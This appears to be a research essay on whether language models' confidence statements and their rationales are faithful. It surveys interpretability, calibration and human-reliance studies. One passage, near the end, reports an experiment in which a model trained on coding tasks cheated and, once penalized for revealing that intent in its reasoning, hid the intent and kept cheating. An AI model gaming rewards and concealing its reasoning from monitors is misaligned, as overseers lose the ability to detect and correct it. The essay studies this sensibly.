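*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists an account that appeals to what people would say if asked for their reasons. That account is little help in assessing rationales, because it comes close to making any sincere answer correct by definition.

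People's sincere answers can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them or did not notice that anything had. In one, people wrote essays against their own views, and their attitudes moved toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new attitudes.

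Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgments by applying general theories about what causes what, not by observing their own thinking. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but only because the theory happens to fit. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental program was continuing its work.

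Language models learn from text full of the same theories. A model can write that conflicting sources made it unsure because they usually make people unsure. If the sources conflict and this lowered the model's confidence, the rationale is correct, but someone who had read only the sources could have written it. A convincing test of self-knowledge therefore needs a cause that nobody would guess.

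### Changing the reasons to see whether the number moves

Researchers can test a rationale by changing either its text or the evidence it cites, and then asking for the confidence again.

| Change | Expected result if the rationale is faithful | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a stated reason | Confidence moves away from what the reason supported | Another reason may make up for the missing one |
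| Edit a reason to support a different conclusion | Confidence follows the edit | The model may follow any text it reads |
| Replace the rationale with unrelated text | Confidence returns to its level without a rationale | Strange text may itself cause doubt |
| Change the evidence | Confidence changes most when the cited evidence changes | The rationale may cite the evidence but misdescribe its effect |

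The first three changes work only if the rationale comes before the number. Changing the evidence also works for explanations written afterwards.

dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, tried replacement. They had four models classify tweets in a disaster dataset and quote the words that supported each classification. Quoting the tweet improved the models' confidence estimates, whether the quotation came before or after the classification. When the researchers replaced valid quotations with irrelevant ones, confidence fell significantly.

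This shows that the confidence responded to the quotation. It is weaker evidence that the original quotation was the model's reason, because a model might lower its confidence whenever an answer comes with a bad argument. A stricter test would substitute other words from the tweet that support the classification equally well. If the confidence stayed the same, it would depend on having some good evidence rather than on the particular words the model quoted.

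*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's explanation for a prediction is faithful. The model classifies a text with its own explanation as supporting material, then makes the smallest edits to the explanation that would justify a different label. In a new session, the model classifies the text again with the edited explanation. If it now chooses the intended label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

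Researchers could test a stated reason for confidence by changing "the guideline may be out of date" to "the guideline is current" and checking whether the stated confidence rises. But a suggestible model would pass this test with almost any explanation, including one that had nothing to do with its original judgment. Passing therefore shows that the model can use the stated reason, but not that it used that reason when it first judged its confidence.

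### When the wording matters more than the reasons

Phrases that carry no evidence may also affect confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for phrases in the reasoning of seven models that predicted the models' confidence. It mainly measured the probability a model gave its chosen option after reasoning, not a confidence the model stated. Some of the phrases associated with higher confidence sound hesitant, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "options hmm". Phrases about checking for mistakes were associated with lower confidence.

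To test for causation, Ozaki and colleagues told seven models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most associated with high confidence. Avoiding the phrases lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in six models and left it unchanged in the seventh. They take this as evidence that the phrases affect confidence. However, telling the models to use the phrases also lowered the ECE in five of the seven. For Phi-4 mini, the ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 when the model avoided the phrases and to 0.132 when it used them.

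Opposite instructions did not have opposite effects, as they should have if the phrases just made models overconfident. The instructions also made the models write new reasoning, which sometimes led to different answers. Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5% when it had to use the phrases. The experiment shows that changing how a model reasons can change its confidence, but not that these phrases are responsible.

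Other evidence comes from an experiment in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), in which a model stated its confidence in the same partial solutions under different conditions. On average, it was more confident when the prompt contained additional context than in the baseline condition. The reasons were identical, so they can't explain the difference. A rationale that mentioned only the steps of the solution would therefore leave out something that affected the stated confidence.

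### Tracing uncertainty to conflicting evidence

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried to make explanations of uncertainty more faithful. Their method, CLUE, applies to a claim accompanied by two or more pieces of evidence. The model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE then works in three steps:

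1. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts, −Σ p log p. Entropy is highest when all three are equally likely.
2. It uses the model's attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each part of the text, to find pairs of passages that matter to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives the model the three most important pairs and has it state a verdict and explain how they affect its confidence. One version of CLUE also steers the model's attention toward these passages as it writes.

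The explanation comes after the verdict, so it cannot have produced the uncertainty, but it can be tested for whether it mentions what did. Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the input, measure how much the entropy of the verdict probabilities changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If the probabilities go from 80%, 10% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.03. The inserted word had a large effect, so a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention it.

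Their measure, Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = (mean change if mentioned − mean change if not) / SD × √(m(1 − m))

where SD is the standard deviation of all the changes and m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. If two mentioned words changed the entropy by 0.40 and 0.20, and two unmentioned words changed it by 0.10 each, r would be 0.82. A value of 0 means that explanations mention influential and uninfluential words equally often.

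Sun and colleagues used 600 examples from each of two fact-checking datasets. When they simply asked three models to explain their uncertainty by pointing to conflicts in the evidence, every correlation was negative, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. None of the correlations was negative with CLUE. For Qwen2.5 14B on one dataset, r rose from −0.080 to 0.089, and to 0.102 with attention steering.

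An r of 0.102 is a real improvement, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test is also narrow, because an explanation passes if it mentions the inserted word, even if it gets the word's effect backwards. Random adjectives are a poor substitute for a conflict between two studies, and entropy is a different measure of confidence from a number the model states.

Still, the baseline result is a warning that a model asked to explain its uncertainty by citing conflicts produces the sort of explanation people expect, whether or not those conflicts caused the uncertainty. CLUE's explanations were also more faithful with attention steering but more plausible without it.

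### Where the number comes from inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) leaves rationales aside and examines whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when someone requests it. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a request for one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had to reply without reasoning.

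The experiments rely on a model processing each token using only the tokens before it. The line break right after the answer comes before the request for confidence, so any confidence signal there must have arisen without the request.

Kumaran and colleagues found such a signal by changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token:

- **Steering.** Pushing the activations at the line break toward those typical of high or low confidence raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated. The same change one token later had no effect.
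- **Swapping.** Inserting the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Inserting activations from another high-confidence answer did not have this effect.
- **Restoring.** Scrambling the answer reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer of the network, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% one token later.
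- **Blocking.** Preventing the last token of the prompt from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

They conclude that the model computes its confidence while answering, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored signal contains more information than the probabilities of the words in the answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

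The effects were partial, so other mechanisms may also contribute, and Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the main mechanism, not the only one. In their main experiments, the model gave no rationale between its answer and its confidence number. The experiments therefore show how a model arrives at a confidence without a rationale, but not whether a rationale could change that confidence.

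In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about the eventual confidence built up along the trace and peaked at its last token. Restoring the activations at the line break still recovered much of the confidence, but disrupting them had no more effect than disrupting the next token. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model could still get the same information directly from the trace. A test that only disrupted activations would have wrongly suggested that the line break did not matter.

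### Separate signals for being right and sounding sure

A stored confidence signal is not necessarily accurate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. They looked for one direction in a model's activations that tracks its chance of answering correctly and another that tracks the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's success rate over 50 attempts, even when the prompt did not mention confidence.

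The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04. To see why this matters, suppose the stated confidence depends on the activations h through a direction w, as w · h, and that v is the direction for correctness. Moving the activations by an amount a along v changes the stated confidence by

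w · (h + av) − w · h = a(w · v)

which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. The model's information about whether it will be right could then change without affecting the number it states.

The two signals may still be related, because signals along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together across questions, for example if hard questions lower both. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found them almost as far apart as random ones, but that comparison doesn't measure how the signals vary across questions either.

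Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, the similarity was as low as −0.63. But in the combined task the model had to give its confidence first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The effect may come from the instruction to solve the problem, but it cannot come from the model's written reasoning, so it is weak evidence about prompts in which the rationale comes first.

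The correction method is more persuasive. A simple statistical model estimates the chance of a correct answer from the language model's activations, and a second step steers the stated confidence toward that estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B. The models gave no reasons for the new numbers, and any reasons that left out the steering would have been wrong.

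*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about training. Training Llama 3 8B to state better confidences cut its average overconfidence from 52 points to under 5. The changes inside the model suggested that training had improved how it read out uncertainty it already represented, more than it had changed that uncertainty. Training a model to write a special marker when it became uncertain during reasoning seemed to change the underlying computation more deeply.

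The stated confidence may still contain information that the answer's probability does not. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models the option of declining to answer. The confidence stated in a separate session helped predict when the models would decline, even after accounting for the answer's probability, but it was worse than that probability at identifying correct answers. The models' internal activations held more information than either measure.

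### What is left for a later rationale to do

If a model has stored a confidence by the end of its answer, reasoning before the answer can still shape that confidence, but a rationale written after the number can't affect it. It is less clear whether a rationale between the answer and the number has an effect, because the model may retrieve the stored confidence or revise it. When Damani and colleagues had a model write several analyses of one answer, the confidences were usually close together, as they would be if the model relied mainly on the stored confidence. But in experiments by Mei and colleagues, models' calibration error changed after they looked for flaws in a trace, so later text probably has some influence.

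Researchers could measure how much the stored signal and the written rationale each influence the stated confidence by combining the swap experiment with a replacement test. They would take two answers, one with high confidence and one with low, and have the model write a rationale for each. In one run they would swap only the stored signals, and in another only the rationales. If the stated confidence followed the signals and not the rationales, the rationales would be only commentary. If it followed the rationales, the written reasons would be partly responsible for it, though researchers would still need to rule out the effects of the rationales' length and tone.

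A faithful report of the stored signal might also disappoint readers. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the number reflects nothing more specific, the honest explanation is that the answer seems to fit poorly, and a detailed story about an outdated guideline would be an embellishment.

### How far reasoning traces explain the result

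A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so the trace is more likely to have produced the result. *RFEval* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful trace. First, the reasoning, explanation and answer must take consistent positions, and any change of position must be traceable to a specific step or premise. Second, the reasoning must affect what follows, which *RFEval* tests by inserting reasoning that argues for a different answer. A model that reads an inserted argument for B and then answers A without identifying a flaw in the argument fails the test.

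Training that rewards results can weaken the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) summarizes *RFEval* as finding that reinforcement-style objectives can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy stays the same. Accuracy scores can therefore fail to reveal the problem.

A trace can also affect confidence without giving a good reason for it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. On one dataset, the more often a trace mentioned the predicted answer, the higher the probability the model tended to give that answer, even when it was wrong. In another experiment, the models reasoned and answered repeatedly while seeing all their earlier attempts. After one round, they gave their answers a probability close to 1 but did not become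 more accurate. The trace raised the probability through repetition and commitment, much as seeing Sylvia caused the belief about a scalded leg without being a reason for it.

Stated confidence may depend even less on the reasoning steps. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, for the models and task it covers, stated confidence reflects a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. Internal activations showed whether a calculation was using corrupted input, but the stated confidence did not reflect a graded inspection of the steps. Reasoning could still play a larger role in other models or tasks. When Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and checks from a reasoning trace, calibration got much worse, so at least some of the text mattered, whether or not the model used it as evidence.

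Rewarding or penalizing the text of rationales to improve them can make them less honest. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed this in an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under too much of this pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They recommend against applying strong optimization pressure to written reasoning.

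The experiment concerned cheating, not confidence, but a reward for rationales that look good could fail in the same way. A model that loses points for admitting that it guessed may learn to leave out the admission and keep guessing. The reward that Damani and colleagues used scores only the answer and the stated confidence, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to hide guessing, but it also gives the model no direct incentive to explain its confidence truthfully.

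### Whether an unfaithful rationale can still be useful

One could reply that readers care about making good decisions, not about a model's inner workings. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg give a clear example of the difference. In their example, a system claims to highlight the words behind its decision, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking explanations, even though none of them described the system's reasoning.

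For many purposes the reply is correct. If a model's answer includes a warning that a dosing guideline changed last month, a nurse can look up the guideline. The warning is helpful if the guideline did change, even if an unfamiliar drug name caused the model's low confidence. The superstitious lawyer's argument is equally good evidence for a jury, whatever he relies on.

The reply fails when someone uses the rationale to decide whether the doubt still applies. Suppose the nurse finds the new guideline, confirms that the dose is unchanged and concludes that the model's answer is safe. If the low confidence actually came from the drug's name, the model may have confused the drug with a similar one, and checking the guideline doesn't rule that out. A developer who added the latest guidelines to the system would not fix this either, because the model would still confuse the two drugs.

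## Whether the rationale helps a reader decide what to trust

The remaining criterion is value in Murphy's sense, which judges a rationale by the decisions people make with it. A rationale is effective in this sense if it leads people to accept right answers more often and to reject or check wrong ones more often. A nurse who checks the guideline and then accepts an answer about the wrong drug has made a bad decision because of a convincing rationale.

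### Trust and appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject or check its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Appropriate reliance differs from higher trust. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and three groups of readers decide which answers to accept. A good decision means accepting a right answer or not accepting a wrong one.

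| What readers see | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42 | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| Answer with a persuasive rationale | 54 | 34 | 88 | 60 |
| Answer with a rationale that exposes errors | 48 | 10 | 58 | 78 |

The persuasive rationale raises trust a great deal but makes decisions slightly worse. Decisions improve much more with the rationale that exposes errors, although trust falls a little. The count treats accepting a wrong answer and double-checking a right one as equally bad. For a drug dose, accepting a wrong answer is usually worse, which would further favor the rationale that exposes errors.

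### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities. The table shows how well the people's estimates and the model's confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. Newer models have since replaced the three models tested.

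| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The second experiment, with 179 people, comes close to varying the reasons while holding the confidence constant. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence, and to follow this with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model.

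Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognizing right answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence supported no difference between the two. They suggest that readers treated length as a sign of accuracy.

However, the models had to invent reasons to suit a confidence someone else had chosen. In one question, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and the task is to say what the two have in common immediately afterwards. The right answer is velocity. Told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Made-up doubts like this can't help a reader find errors, so the experiment is weak evidence about the reasons a model gives for its own confidence. Some explanations also contained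 extra expressions of doubt, so the experiment did not hold the stated confidence perfectly constant.

When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' calibration and AUROC improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Across these experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps only someone who can check it, leave the question open or think of a better answer.

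### How readers interpret hedges

A few words of doubt can change people's decisions even when no reason is given for the doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

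The researchers put hedges on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows that hedging can make people more cautious, but not that they can use a model's hedges to find its mistakes. The result also means that a first-person rationale could work better than an impersonal one with the same content.

People also disagree about what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, and for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for this. So if a model chose "possible" only to match a probability, a patient could read too much into it.

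Hedges can also show politeness to someone of higher status or limit how far the speaker is committed to a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also emphasizes the second use. Confident speakers tend to be persuasive at first but lose credibility when they are wrong, while people who hedge keep trust more easily. Listeners protect themselves by judging how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds. With a language model, they can't judge the speaker's intentions, and they often ask about subjects they know too little about to judge plausibility.

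Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some of these human practices, an approach they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. Speakers convey information by adapting to the listener, the stakes and their own responsibility for a claim, and models currently leave out much of it. They may not express doubt at all. In a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

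If a model imitated polite hedging, though, readers could learn less from its hedges about whether its answers were right. Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but people also read meaning into how round they are. They usually take 65% as an approximation, whereas 52% suggests a precision that the model may not have.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation can reveal an error by contradicting the answer it is meant to support. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions after seeing Theta's responses, half of which were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer, not for a stated confidence.

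The first two result columns below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show people's accuracy when half of Theta's answers are right, as in the experiment, and what it would be if 90% were right and people behaved the same way.

| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy, half right | Accuracy, 90% right |
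|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is closer to appropriate reliance. But if the model were right 90% of the time, people would do better with an explanation than with sources alone, because they would agree more often and the model would usually be right. Someone who accepted every answer would then be right 90% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. People can therefore become more accurate just by deferring to the model more, so a test of a rationale needs to report results separately for right and wrong answers.

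Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not create the contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

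This result is a problem for anyone trying to write better explanations. Removing the contradiction from the Brazil explanation would make it read better, but if the answer stayed the same, readers would lose the clue that it was wrong.

### Changing the reasons but not the number

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons people saw while keeping the stated certainty fixed. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with a model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. One group also read reasons for the model's uncertainty, produced with CLUE, the method that traces uncertainty to conflicts in the evidence. Another group read reasons for the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, people chose whether to use the model's prediction or do more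 research.

| Reasons shown with the number | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| For the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| For the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The reasons had no statistically significant effect on how often people used right or wrong predictions. The gap between the first two result columns, which measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, was between 36 and 40 points in every group. The explanations may have saved some reading, because people opened fewer documents and made similar decisions.

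This study is the most direct test of whether reasons help once readers know the stated confidence, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless. All participants could read the evidence, and those without an explanation read more of it, which could hide a benefit of the explanation. The study also had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

The quality of the explanations matters too. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. The explanation of uncertainty cited a sentence denying this as evidence against the claim, then cited the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence as evidence for it. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

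The number could also mislead readers. The model's verdict on the windmill claim was "False", with a certainty of 31%. The researchers calculated this percentage from the entropy of the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". It was not the model's estimate of its chance of being right, which would be at least 50% for the more likely of two options. A reader could therefore wrongly take 31% to mean that the verdict was probably wrong. Explaining clearly what the percentage meant might have helped people more than either set of reasons.

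Other studies provide only indirect evidence:

- In an evaluation of CLUE by Sun and colleagues, people saw the same verdict and number with three alternative explanations. They rated qualities such as helpfulness and coverage, but such ratings don't show whether an explanation improves decisions.
- In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model and its uncertainty scores. In 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions, they agreed with the model. When they then saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence in the prediction rose in four cases, each time because the explanation matched their own doubts. An explanation of uncertainty can apparently make a prediction more credible.
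- *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how finely a display broke down a model's uncertainty. Some displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to as little as 3.96 on a five-point scale. The effect did not differ reliably between right and wrong model answers, so the displays made people more doubtful in general.

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of the rationale from that of the number. Steyvers and colleagues had models invent reasons to match a fixed confidence, and Warren and colleagues kept the number fixed but let everyone consult the evidence. A cleaner test would show one group a model's own confidence and its own reasons, with no other evidence to consult. A second group would see the same confidence with reasons of equal length that the model had written for a different attempt at the question. If the first group were better at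 telling right answers from wrong ones, the benefit would have to come from the reasons.

### Training a model on what readers conclude

In 2024, two groups trained models based on what readers would conclude from the models' text. The models are now obsolete, but the methods are still the clearest examples of this approach.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used one model as a speaker and another as a listener. The speaker gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program removed the answer from each response, and the listener decided from the remaining text whether to accept it. Training then favored some outcomes over others, in this order:

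1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training, leaving out questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 afterwards. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. Training for correctness alone raised the simulated listener's AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.58, while listener-based training raised it to 0.74. Part of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer, which it did on 1% of the test questions before training and 25% afterwards.

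The training did not necessarily produce better reasons. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the original model supported its correct answer with an invented memory of reading about it in school. The trained model stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A reader would be right to accept the answer, but the only sign of that in the rationale is its tone.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The aim is for readers to make such forecasts instead of simply accepting or rejecting the text. For example, a doctor might read a model's clinical note and then estimate the probability of each diagnosis.

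They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarized these into one paragraph, with confidences that reflected how often each claim appeared, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

reward = ln(probability the reader gives the true answer)

A simulated reader read the text and assigned a probability to the true diagnosis. The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is −0.51 at 60% and −2.30 at 10%. The loophole that Damani and colleagues found in a logarithmic reward doesn't work here, because a deliberately wrong answer doesn't raise the probability given to the true one.

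Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's text than from the text of versions trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or better. The benefit carried over to biographies, although the training used only trivia questions. But a sample biography contains phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" without explaining where the estimates come from. So the method teaches a model to communicate its confidence clearly, which is only part of what a rationale should do.

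Some prominent later methods, including those of Damani and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues, do not involve readers in training. Researchers still run experiments with readers, as Warren and colleagues did in 2026, but mostly to evaluate explanations rather than train models.

### Persuasive rationales

The main objection to judging rationales by their effect on people is that a rationale readers like can still mislead them. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's confidence whether or not that confidence was warranted. Ordinary training may make this worse. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to write convincingly about answers it has little confidence in.

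The usual safeguard is to score readers' decisions against what turns out to be true, rather than ask whether they found the rationale convincing. A rationale that makes readers overconfident may leave them more satisfied, but it worsens their Brier score. Both methods from 2024 have this safeguard because they reward text according to whether the reader's conclusion is correct.

This safeguard depends on the quality of the test. Researchers need questions with known answers, but people often need a rationale most when nobody can tell them the answer. A model could also learn to exploit quirks of a simulated reader that people don't share. Band and colleagues tried to limit this by penalizing the model for departing too far from its original behavior.

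Even a perfect score would not show that readers had relied on good reasons. If a model sounds sure only when it is right, readers can decide well from its tone alone, and a rationale of "Duh" works as well as an argument. An argument is more useful when the model sounds just as sure of a wrong answer on a subject unfamiliar to it, because readers can check the argument's steps.
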